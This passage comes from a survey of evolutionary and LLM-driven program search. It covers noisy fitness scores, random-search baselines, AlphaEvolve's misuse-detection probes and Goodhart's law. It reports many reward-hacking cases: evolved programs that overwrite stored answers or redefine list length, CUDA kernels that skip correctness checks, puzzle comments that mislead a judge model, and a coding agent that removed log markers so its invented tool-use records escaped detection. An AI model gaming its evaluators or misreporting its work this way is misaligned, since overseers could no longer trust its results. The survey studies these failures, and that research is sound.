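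Aging doesn't remove luck from the final choice, because the algorithm returns the network with the highest accuracy recorded at any point in the search. In practice, the researchers tested the 20 best networks from each experiment again after enlarging and retraining them.

### Counting operations instead of measuring time

Someone who needs a fast network could add its running time to the score. It is often easier to count the arithmetic operations the network performs on each input, because the count follows from the architecture and is the same on every machine. But running time also depends on how data moves through memory and how much work the hardware can do at once.

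Two cells with equal operation counts can take different amounts of time to run. In a hypothetical example, each cell has four equally large operations that take 1 millisecond each. All four read the input directly in the first cell, while in the second they form a chain. A processor that can run four such operations at the same time finishes the first cell in 1 millisecond, but takes 4 milliseconds for the second because each operation has to wait for the one before it. A processor that runs one operation at a time takes 4 milliseconds for either cell.

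Real and colleagues counted the operations their networks used, and describe the evolved networks as faster than those found by reinforcement learning because the evolved ones used fewer. In the same paper, they warn that researchers define the count in different ways, and that one graphics processor can be twice as fast as another.

The cost of training a network can change even when the number of operations doesn't. The researchers modified one version, AmoebaNet-D, by hand to make it train faster. Besides changing some operations, they stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. This doesn't change the number of operations, but it reduces the amount of data to move, and many processors handle the shorter numbers faster. AmoebaNet-D won a competition to train an ImageNet classifier to a set accuracy at the lowest price. Training it cost $49.30, 16% better than the runner-up on the same hardware.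 For another version, AmoebaNet-B, the researchers ran the search on the type of chip that would run the final network, so that selection could take account of how the architecture suited that chip.

#### Speed as an unwritten criterion

The fitness function for AmoebaNet-A measured only accuracy, but Real and colleagues suspect that their search also selected for speed. Each processor worked independently and reported its network as soon as training ended, so a network that trained quickly could become a parent sooner.

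This could matter, judging by the published figures. Training 20,000 networks on 450 processors in seven days allows about 3.8 hours per network. The population of 100 turned over completely in about 50 minutes, so training took up most of the time between generations. If two equally accurate new designs each leave two successful offspring per generation, but one trains in three hours and the other in four, then after 12 hours the faster design has 16 descendants in the latest generation and the slower one has 8.

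Speed would help a design only if it was spreading, because a design that merely replaced itself would gain nothing from doing so more often. Real and colleagues present this idea as speculation and did not test it. If they are right, the extra criterion came from how the computers shared the work, so reading the fitness function would not have revealed it.

### Comparison with random search

High final accuracy is weak evidence that a search method works. People design the search space to contain good networks, so a program that picks architectures at random may do well too. Li and Talwalkar argue in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that the field had not properly compared search methods with random selection. The ENAS paper had compared its result with a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper had used 8 on one task and 24 on another.

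Li and Talwalkar ran random search with the same computing budget as DARTS and dropped weak candidates early. They trained random architectures for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this selection up to 300 epochs. This tested more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days. They also tried random search with shared weights, which used a super-network to score 2,000 random architectures in each of four trials.

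One task was to predict the next word in a collection of English text. The measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 56 means the network's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 56 equally likely words. The table shows how the best architecture from each search did at different stages of its final training.

| Search | Validation perplexity, 300 epochs | Validation perplexity, 3,600 epochs | Test perplexity |
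|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun | 64.0 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 63.9 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights, run 1 | 63.8 | 57.8 | 55.5 |
| Random search with shared weights, run 2 | 63.9 | 58.8 | 56.5 |

Two runs of random search with shared weights, differing only in their random seeds, produced the best and worst architectures in the table. Their results are one point apart, which is more than the difference between DARTS and either kind of random search. ENAS's published result was 56.3, but Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it. A hand-designed network did better than all of these, with a score of 54.4 (lower is better).

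On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping reached an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS still beat this random search on both tasks, but by much less than in earlier comparisons.

In the same table, the four architectures were within 0.2 points of one another after 300 epochs of training, so a search that stopped there would have ranked them almost at random. The gap later widened to a full point, and the DARTS architecture, which was the worst of the four after 300 epochs, was second best after 3,600.

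#### Replies to the criticism

Random search doesn't always do as well as the alternatives, and in Real and colleagues' comparison it did worse than evolution. Li and Talwalkar object that this version of random search trained every candidate in full, and that dropping the weak ones early would have made it perform much better. Real and colleagues accept that random search might find equally good networks if it ran for long enough.

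Another defence of the search is that the proxy may be at fault. Shu and colleagues cite work by Christian Sciuto and others, who also found that random search could match established methods and traced some of the failures to weight sharing. If the shared weights rank the candidates wrongly, even a perfect search will choose the wrong one.

Such disputes are hard to settle when one run takes days and published methods omit details. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers from leading conferences and found that nobody could reproduce any of them exactly, because each lacked the random seeds or some of the code. The 2019 paper *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* is named for this problem (NAS stands for neural architecture search). *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), subtitled "NAS Evaluation is (Now) Surprisingly Easy", collects benchmarks that store or predict how well architectures perform, so a researcher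 can simulate a whole search on an ordinary processor.

With these benchmarks, researchers can quickly repeat a search many times and see how much of a result is due to luck. One that Chen and Hsieh used returns an architecture's test accuracy in milliseconds. But its largest search space has 363,648 architectures, compared with about 10¹⁸ in the standard DARTS space, so a method that does well on it might still fail in a larger space.

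### AlphaEvolve's classifiers

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their evaluator was better than those in most of these searches because the probes were small enough for the program to train each one properly, without using a super-network or enlarging the probes afterwards. The difficulties came from the scoring formula and from noise.

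The formula multiplied several error rates by weights and took the largest result as the score, so a lower score was better:

$$\text{score} = \max\,(200\,a,\; 40\,b,\; 6.7\,c,\; 4\,d,\; 4\,e)$$

Here $a$ is the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts, $b$ the rate on long harmless prompts, and $c$ the rate on harmless questions about security. The share of attacks missed is $d$ for short prompts and $e$ for long ones. The paper's appendix gives $b$ a weight of 40, but its main text describes the score as excluding false alarms on long prompts.

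The next table applies this formula, as given in the appendix, to the test results of the starting design and the two evolved designs that Kramár and colleagues chose. These results come from later tests with retrained probes, so the calculated scores only illustrate the arithmetic and are not the scores from the search.

| Weighted error | Attention probe (starting design) | Early evolved design | Final evolved design |
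|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary prompts | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| False alarms, long prompts | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| False alarms, security questions | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 3.52 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Score | 3.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The score is the largest of the five numbers, so only the worst one counts. The attention probe's worst number was for attacks it missed in long prompts. Its false alarms on ordinary prompts could have risen from 0.3% to 1.7% without changing the score. Only a fix for long prompts could lower the score, and the search found one early.

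#### Rediscovering MultiMax

A rough calculation shows how badly a long prompt can dilute the attention probe's weighted average. Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens (pieces of text) long, and each of those tokens weighs 148 times as much as a harmless one. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the request has 94% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the average length of the long prompts in the tests, it has only 0.3%.

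The researchers' own remedy, MultiMax, uses several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one gives to any token:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ represents token $j$ and $v_h$ represents the pattern head $h$ has learned to detect. Adding harmless tokens can't lower the maximum. AlphaEvolve's early design was MultiMax with a learned weight added for each head. The final design also used the lowest scores, gates that could turn signals up or down, and penalties that kept the weights small and the heads different from one another.

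The more tokens a prompt has, the higher their maximum score is likely to be by chance, just as the best score in a search is likely to be higher when more noisy scores are compared. A probe that relies on the maximum can therefore raise false alarms on long prompts. The hand-built MultiMax probe did so on 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with twice as many heads did so on 82%, compared with 1.7% for AlphaEvolve's final design.

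#### How much of the gain was real

Kramár and colleagues plotted the best score over the run and found a large drop near the beginning. They believe much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", since some random seeds happen to suit the weighted score. They reduced the problem by having the evaluator train each candidate with several seeds.

The researchers report that the run closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. In the paper's main comparison, which uses different weights and retrained probes, the error fell by only a little over a quarter. They acknowledge that the evolved designs improved less on the test data than the plot suggests.

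Still, the improvement was probably not just luck. The researchers trained every design with 100 seeds and estimated how often each would win if they repeated the whole procedure. The final evolved design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time.

However, the test data were not entirely separate from the search. AlphaEvolve's score included some of the long prompts that the paper otherwise kept for evaluation, so the results on long prompts may overstate how well the evolved designs perform. Kramár and colleagues checked the designs on a different language model and on unrelated tasks, such as classifying news stories. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, both evolved designs and the attention probe had a median of about 0.983. They take this as a sign that the overlap did little harm. But the check shows only that the evolved designs matched their starting point on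 tasks that didn't require handling inputs much longer than those in training. It can't confirm the gain on long prompts, which was the reason for choosing these designs.

#### Strange comments late in the run

Towards the end of the run, the best programs began to contain comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The researchers attribute this to one of their prompts, in which they asked the language model for an idea that nobody else would have and told it to "Make it crazy with a capital C". Comments don't affect how a program runs, so they can't change its score. Once a successful program contained some, selection didn't favor removing them, and they were fed back to the language model whenever that program served as an example.

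Kramár and colleagues report one outright exploit, from another search that evolved prompts for attacking the classifiers. Some of those prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes.

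## Do evolutionary systems that use language models exploit their scores?

A random mutation carries no information about what a program is for, but a language model has learned from huge amounts of human writing and code, so its edits might resemble those of a sensible programmer. Like a programmer, it perhaps wouldn't repair a sorting routine by making it return an empty list.

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) write in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that language models have picked up a sense of what people find interesting, which keeps their discoveries in line with "human curiosity and problem-solving heuristics". Within days of announcing the system, its developers admitted that some of its programs had avoided the correctness test.

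Dharna and colleagues conclude that language models don't eliminate such failures and can "supercharge" them. A few cases are enough to support the claim that the failures persist, but the claim that language models can make them worse needs a comparison with searches that work differently, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

### Programs that interfered with their own test

Alex Novikov, one of the researchers behind FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues about several kinds of exploit that the team saw in its evolved programs:

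- Some programs altered their inputs, or variables that other parts of the software used.
- Some returned the wrong type of output, such as complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones.
- Some returned structures that set off a special case in the scoring code, such as a collection of identical vectors.
- In one case, a program located the stored correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

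The wrong type of number could raise the score if the formula subtracts squares as a penalty. Subtracting the square of a real number never raises the score, but imaginary numbers have negative squares, so subtracting those does. Identical vectors could pass a rule about pairs of different vectors, much as GenProg's empty list passed the sorting test.

Novikov describes the language models of that time as very simple, with no advanced knowledge of the mathematics, and attributes FunSearch's success to many small improvements in the code. The exploits may also have built up through many small changes, which would have required little insight from the model.

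Novikov also suspects that code is more prone to exploits than narrower kinds of candidate, because a program can affect the environment that runs it. The networks that NEAT evolves can only output numbers, but one of GenProg's programs deleted its target files long before language models wrote mutations.

### A list that supplied its own length

A candidate program in AlphaEvolve can change what the evaluation function measures, even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the function itself. One mathematician who used the system reported that it had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". The evaluator then used the candidate's own code to calculate the list's length.

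Suppose the task is to find as many points as possible that satisfy some rule, and the score is the length of the list of points. A list of 12 valid points could then return 1,000 as its length. The evaluator would run exactly as written and give the wrong score.

This user was one of 11 mathematicians studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. The paper calls reward hacking, the usual machine learning term for this kind of exploit, a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments. Another participant said that runs that seemed to be going well had often turned out to be cheating. Google's own early users had also seen candidates get high scores by returning unexpected types, as FunSearch's programs did.

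### Comments that misled the judge

ACES (Pourcel et al., 2024) uses a language model as part of its evaluator. The system generates programming puzzles and tries to collect as many kinds as possible. One model writes a puzzle and its solution for a given set of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. After the system checks that the solution works, a second model labels the code with the skills the puzzle requires, from a list of ten. The puzzle then goes into a MAP-Elites archive, which has a place for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of skills.

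Dharna and colleagues report an experiment in which the archive started with only three puzzles. The first model began to put detailed comments above its code that described the puzzle as needing skills such as tree traversal. The code was simple and had nothing to do with those skills, but the second model copied them into its labels. As a result, most of the archive filled up, and the collection looked far more varied than it was.

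These comments could affect selection, unlike the "Holographic Attention" comments in Kramár and colleagues' search, because the ACES evaluator's input included them. A comment could therefore give a puzzle a new place in the archive.

The first model may have named particular skills in its comments simply because its prompt asked for those skills. This explanation is simpler than Dharna and colleagues' claim that the model lied. The archive then kept the puzzles that received new labels because of their comments. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by showing the second model only the solution code, without the description.

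Rainbow Teaming, another system from 2024, had a similar problem. It used MAP-Elites to evolve prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A prompt's fitness was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. Some evolved prompts were so unusual that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, and found it harder to exploit.

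### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system designed to replace the kernels in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, with faster ones. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing kernels.

The AI CUDA Engineer uses language models to translate a PyTorch operation into a working kernel, then evolves the kernel for speed. A kernel's output must match PyTorch's within a small tolerance to pass the correctness test. The score is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. In each round, the models receive up to five earlier kernels that passed the test, ordered from slowest to fastest, and generate four new ones.

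Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). But when Lange and colleagues tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, they reported a median speedup of only 1.34 times. The largest speedups came from a few operations at the top of the range, where exploits are also most likely to appear.

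Sakana had already thrown out some early results because kernels were reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. Such a kernel can be extremely fast because it skips the calculation. After the announcement, a Twitter user called main_horse tested the published kernels and found another exploit, in which a memory fault in the evaluation code let some kernels avoid the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed this, apologised and promised to revise the paper.

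Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a single speedup of 100 times adds about 0.5 to an average over 200 tasks.

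Flaws in the benchmark were partly responsible. Some tasks compared the new kernel with inefficient PyTorch code, so a large speedup was easy to get. In others, the correct outputs were very small, and a kernel that returns only zeros will pass if every correct value is smaller than the tolerance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found problems in about 40 tasks. The benchmark's makers later repaired it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists another common exploit, in which the model calls existing high-level operations instead of writing a kernel.

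For the revision, Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several kinds of input and measures its speed in more than one way. The system still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, a far smaller improvement than the company had first claimed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus code that lets the model read and edit files. An agent can rewrite this code to produce a new agent, but the language model stays the same. The system scores the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has.

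After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These agents might have adapted to the particular tests, so Zhang and colleagues tried them on other tasks and with other language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent. It also kept its advantage on SWE-bench with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved only slightly on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. Most of the improvement on SWE-bench therefore seems real, though some of what evolved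 on Polyglot was probably specific to Polyglot.

#### The missing markers

The goal of a different experiment was to stop the language model from reporting tool use that had not happened. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a false record of running a tool. One such record listed six successful tests, none of which had run.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers in its log whenever it actually used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too, so finding them in the model's own text revealed a false record. On each of three tasks, an agent could score 1 point if the check found no false records, and up to 1 more if the model used tools every time it should have.

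Over 150 rounds, the best agent without an exploit averaged 1.67 out of 2.0, equivalent to two perfect tasks and one with half marks. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but its code no longer wrote the markers, which the instructions had said not to change. The model still invented tool use, but the check could not detect the false records without those markers.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, because exploits were more frequent when the agents could read it. The edit that removed the markers replaced them with a more structured log, which looks like ordinary tidying, so the language model may not have been trying to defeat the check. The resulting agent still received a perfect score, and the researchers discovered the problem only by looking at the changes.

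### What language models change

Sims's creatures existed only as data inside a simulator, and they had no way to reach the program that measured their speed except through a bug in the physics. A program evolved by a language model runs as code, often on the same computer as its evaluator. Unless something separates the two, the program may be able to change the test that scores it.

Language models also make complicated exploits easier to find. Suppose that redefining the length of a list takes 60 characters. With 95 characters on a keyboard, there are about 10¹¹⁸ strings of that length, so a random mutation has essentially no chance of producing the right one. The definition would have to arise in stages, but an incomplete definition usually just breaks the program. A language model can write the whole definition in one edit because its training data contains many similar ones.

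Once an exploit exists, selection can spread it quickly. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit in a task where programs schedule 300 database transactions. The best valid programs scored about 4,400, but one program scored 21,277 by scheduling only three transactions, and the evaluator accepted it.

Suppose that this program joins a population of 39 others that score 4,400 each. With roulette-wheel selection, its chance of being the next parent is

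$$\frac{21{,}277}{21{,}277 + 39 \times 4{,}400} \approx 11\%$$

If all 40 programs had equal scores, a single program with the exploit would have a 2.5% chance of being the next parent. Once ten of the 40 programs contain the exploit, the chance that the next parent has it is 62%. A method that always picks the top scorer would choose a program with the exploit every time. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates.

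Because the parent's code also goes into the language model's prompt, an exploit can influence new programs that don't copy it directly.

### Searches that produced valid results

These systems have also made real discoveries. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the cap set problem, which asks how many points a high-dimensional grid can hold with no three on a line. The researchers noticed a symmetry in some of the evolved code, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and found much larger ones.

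Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The improvements included new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a line in every direction. In some cases, AlphaEvolve generalized results for a few input values into a formula that works for all input values.

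The 11 mathematicians in the other AlphaEvolve study, including the one whose run had redefined the length of a list, ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months and published several papers on what they found. A search that produces exploits can still be useful if its users recognise them.

Scores for mathematical constructions can be harder to exploit, because an evaluator can often check a construction without relying on the program's own report. In a circle-packing problem from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the evolved program proposes only the positions of the centres. The evaluator rejects badly formed answers and calculates the largest possible radius itself, so the program can't inflate its score by claiming a larger one. The paper still leaves the mathematician to choose a score that reflects the intended problem and to prove any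 general result.

### Is evolution responsible?

A language model could produce an exploit on its first attempt, before selection has had any effect. One way to check is independent sampling, which means asking the model for many separate programs, with no parents or archive, and keeping the best.

In October 2026, Oved and colleagues compared independent sampling with three evolutionary methods on five tasks, using the language model GPT-5 mini. They ran each evolutionary method 40 times on each task, for a total of 600 runs. Earlier comparisons usually had both approaches generate the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes the program being edited and part of the archive, so each new program takes about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample takes 4,000 to 6,000. Independent sampling can therefore produce nearly six times as many programs with the same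 number of tokens.

The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score at equal token cost, after the researchers removed exploits. A ratio of 1 means evolution did no better than sampling. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods. The last column counts the GPT-5 mini runs whose highest-scoring program failed to do the task properly or misreported its result.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Another model | Runs won by an exploit |
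|---|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle (Heilbronn problem) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 4 of 113 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 3 of 120 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 22 of 120 |

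With GPT-5 mini, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were all on the triangle problem. By itself, counting tokens instead of programs lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, but removing one exploit cut one method's advantage on the transaction task from 5.06 to 1.02.

Sampling doesn't always do this well. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks, and by more than 50% on data transfers. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out. By then, sampling had nearly levelled off but evolution was still improving, so a longer comparison would probably have favoured evolution. All three models are small and date from 2025, and a stronger model might give different results.

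The exploits depended heavily on the evaluator. In the circle and triangle problems, the evaluators checked the programs' output themselves, and no exploit won any of the 240 runs. The language model also mattered, as none of the Gemini winners on the transaction task left out transactions.

#### Exploits without evolution

Oved and colleagues applied the same checks to the sampled programs but counted exploits only in the evolutionary runs. Their comparison shows that sampling can often match evolution's scores, but it can't show whether sampling produces exploits at the same rate.

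Keeping the best of many independent samples is itself a form of selection. Suppose that one program in 2,000 contains an exploit that beats every valid program. The chance that 8,000 independent samples include at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{8000} \approx 98\%$$

Someone who keeps only the highest scorer will then almost certainly keep an exploit, even without evolution. But only about four of the 8,000 programs would contain it, and the rest would still be available. Evolution can spread one exploit to a third of all candidates, as it did in the transaction task, leaving fewer attempts to improve the valid programs.

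In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared how many loopholes a language model found with and without evolution. They rebuilt 32 real sets of regulations as they had stood before lawmakers or regulators closed known loopholes. The model proposed strategies, which were written plans rather than programs, and a simulator scored the outcomes. With the same number of attempts, the model rediscovered about as many loopholes through independent sampling (53.75%) as through an evolutionary method (53.44%). Evolution was quicker, since its first discoveries covered 43% of the loopholes, compared with 34% for sampling.

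Repeated optimisation may still make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined thousands of runs in which agents kept revising their code to improve a score on public tests. The researchers also ran the code on tests the agents couldn't see. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the runs had improved on the public tests without improving on the hidden ones. After 100 steps, the figure was 57.8%. This measure includes both code that merely fits the public tests too closely and code that tricks the evaluator, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from deliberate-looking exploits like the redefined list.

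## Why does selection find unintended solutions, and how common are they?

Liu and colleagues' language model found about as many loopholes by independent sampling as by evolution. Part of the explanation must therefore apply to any method that generates many candidates and keeps the highest scorers. The rest concerns evolution itself, which reaches its candidates through chains of small mutations. The argument has three premises:

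1. The score isn't exactly what the experimenter cares about. Call the fitness score $F$ and the intended value $U$, which is the score the experimenter would give after learning everything about the candidate. Then $F = U + E$, where $E$ is the error.
2. Selection acts on $F$. A point of error helps a candidate as much as a point of intended value.
3. Some candidates with a large $E$ are easier to reach than candidates with a large $U$.

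For example, if the engineer with the pumps would give the useful network 94 points and the empty one 0, their errors are 0 and 95.

The first two premises imply that high-scoring candidates tend to have errors in their favour. Whether those candidates are also bad depends on how the errors are distributed and which candidates the search can reach.

### When errors follow a bell curve

Suppose that $U$ and $E$ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. A candidate with score $f$ and value $u$ must have an error of $f - u$. The relative probability of that combination is

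$$\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\,\text{var}\,U} - \frac{(f-u)^2}{2\,\text{var}\,E}\right)$$

This is largest where $u/\text{var}\,U = (f-u)/\text{var}\,E$. As a function of $u$ it is another bell curve, so its peak is also its average. Solving for $u$ gives

$$\text{expected } U \text{ given } F = f \;\;=\;\; f\cdot\frac{\text{var}\,U}{\text{var}\,U + \text{var}\,E}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for the intended value and 1 point for the error. The variances are then 4 and 1, and the fraction is 4/5. If a candidate scores 10 points above average, then on average 8 of those points come from its intended value and 2 come from error. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good networks, $U$ didn't vary, so the fraction was zero and the winner's whole lead came from error.

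With errors like these, the winner is overrated but still good, and testing more candidates still helps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that the same fraction applies to all candidates above a high threshold, and shows that the score gradually stops ranking the best candidates correctly. In this example, the correlation between score and value is 0.89 in the whole population but only about 0.4 among candidates that score 10 or more.

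### When large errors are rare but possible

We can add exploits to the example by giving one candidate in 10,000, chosen at random, an extra 20 points of error. The table shows the results when a search keeps the highest scorer.

| Candidates tested | Winner's expected value without exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's expected value with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 1% | 4.4 |
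| 1,000 | 5.8 | 10% | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | nearly 100% | 2.7 |

Testing 1,000 candidates gives a better result than testing 100,000. A small trial would probably not reveal the problem, because 1,000 random candidates have a 90% chance of containing no exploit.

Mathematicians study the general case by looking at the tails of a distribution, or how quickly extreme values become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay, compares two kinds of error. If errors follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the candidates with an error at least 4 standard deviations above average have one at least 5 above. A very high score is therefore extremely unlikely to come from error alone, and most top scorers combine some error with some real value. If the share of candidates with an error above $x$ instead falls in proportion to $x^{-2.5}$, 57% of the candidates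 with an error above 4 also have one above 5. The most likely way to get a very high score is then a huge error combined with an ordinary value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines an error as heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. It shows that if such an error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value does, the expected value of the selected candidates falls back to the population average as the selection threshold rises. Extreme selection then does no better than choosing at random. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

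A search over finitely many candidates has a largest possible error, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in this strict sense. The exploits in the table aren't heavy-tailed either. But a finite search can still show the same rise and fall, as in a simulation from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The candidates were 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user. The measured score underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across all candidates, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, high enough that the measured score would normally be considered a good proxy. But the candidate with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

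It is hard to tell in advance whether a score's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores of tens of thousands of sample texts looked mostly light-tailed, and a separate search for extreme scores made only small gains. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect that later ones may have heavier tails.

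#### Errors that come with low value

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that error and value are rarely independent. For instance, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. The objection applies to many evolved exploits. A sorting program that returns an empty list passes its test because the list is empty, which also makes the program useless.

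This can make selection harmful even when no error is unusually large. If $c$ is the covariance of value and error, which is negative when high errors tend to accompany low values, the fraction for normal distributions becomes

$$\frac{\text{var}\,U + c}{\text{var}\,U + \text{var}\,E + 2c}$$

With a value variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2, or −0.25. If a candidate scores 10 points above average, its value is expected to be 2.5 points below average. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the value varies more than the error. An experimenter who has just written a fitness function usually doesn't know whether this assumption is true.

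### Goodhart's law

These results are attempts to make Goodhart's law precise. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

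- Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses favourable noise. The lucky architectures are an example. Any inexact measure has this problem, but with bell-curve errors it does little damage.
- Extremal: the score tracks the value among ordinary candidates but not at the extremes. Sometimes the score relies on a model that is too simple, as Sims's did when it calculated fast movements with Euler's method. In other cases the measurement itself changes at some point, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Feldt's overflowing brake force was a failure of this kind.
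- Causal: an intervention changes the score without changing the value, as when a teacher alters the students' grades. The program that redefined the length of a list did something similar, although Manheim and Garrabrant have in mind an intervention by the person who uses the measure.
- Adversarial: other people or systems with their own goals respond to the measure. The usual story is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

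Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as one source of selection. Most of the evolved exploits in the earlier sections are extremal. The adversarial kind fits these exploits least well, because an evolved network need not have goals.

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the outcomes instead. They call Goodhart's law benign if the value still rises to its maximum while the score stops ranking the best candidates, weak if the value stays below some ceiling, and strong if it falls to its minimum. In their strong example, the least valuable candidates tend to have the largest errors. With one choice of settings, the average value falls from 1 before selection to about 0.0025 among candidates that score above 20.

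### What mutation can reach

The search described so far draws its candidates at random. A genetic algorithm makes most of its candidates by changing earlier ones, so its chance of finding a solution also depends on how many changes the solution needs and whether each change raises the score. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted.

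Suppose an exploit needs one particular mutation, the intended solution needs three others, and each of these mutations occurs in one child out of 1,000. A population of 300 produces 30,000 children in 100 generations, so the exploit should appear about 30 times. If the other three mutations raise the score only in combination, a child has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting them all at once, and the search will almost certainly never produce one. If each of the three raises the score by itself, the population can collect them one at a time, which takes about 1,000 children per mutation. The search can then find the intended solution, though an exploit may already have taken over the population.

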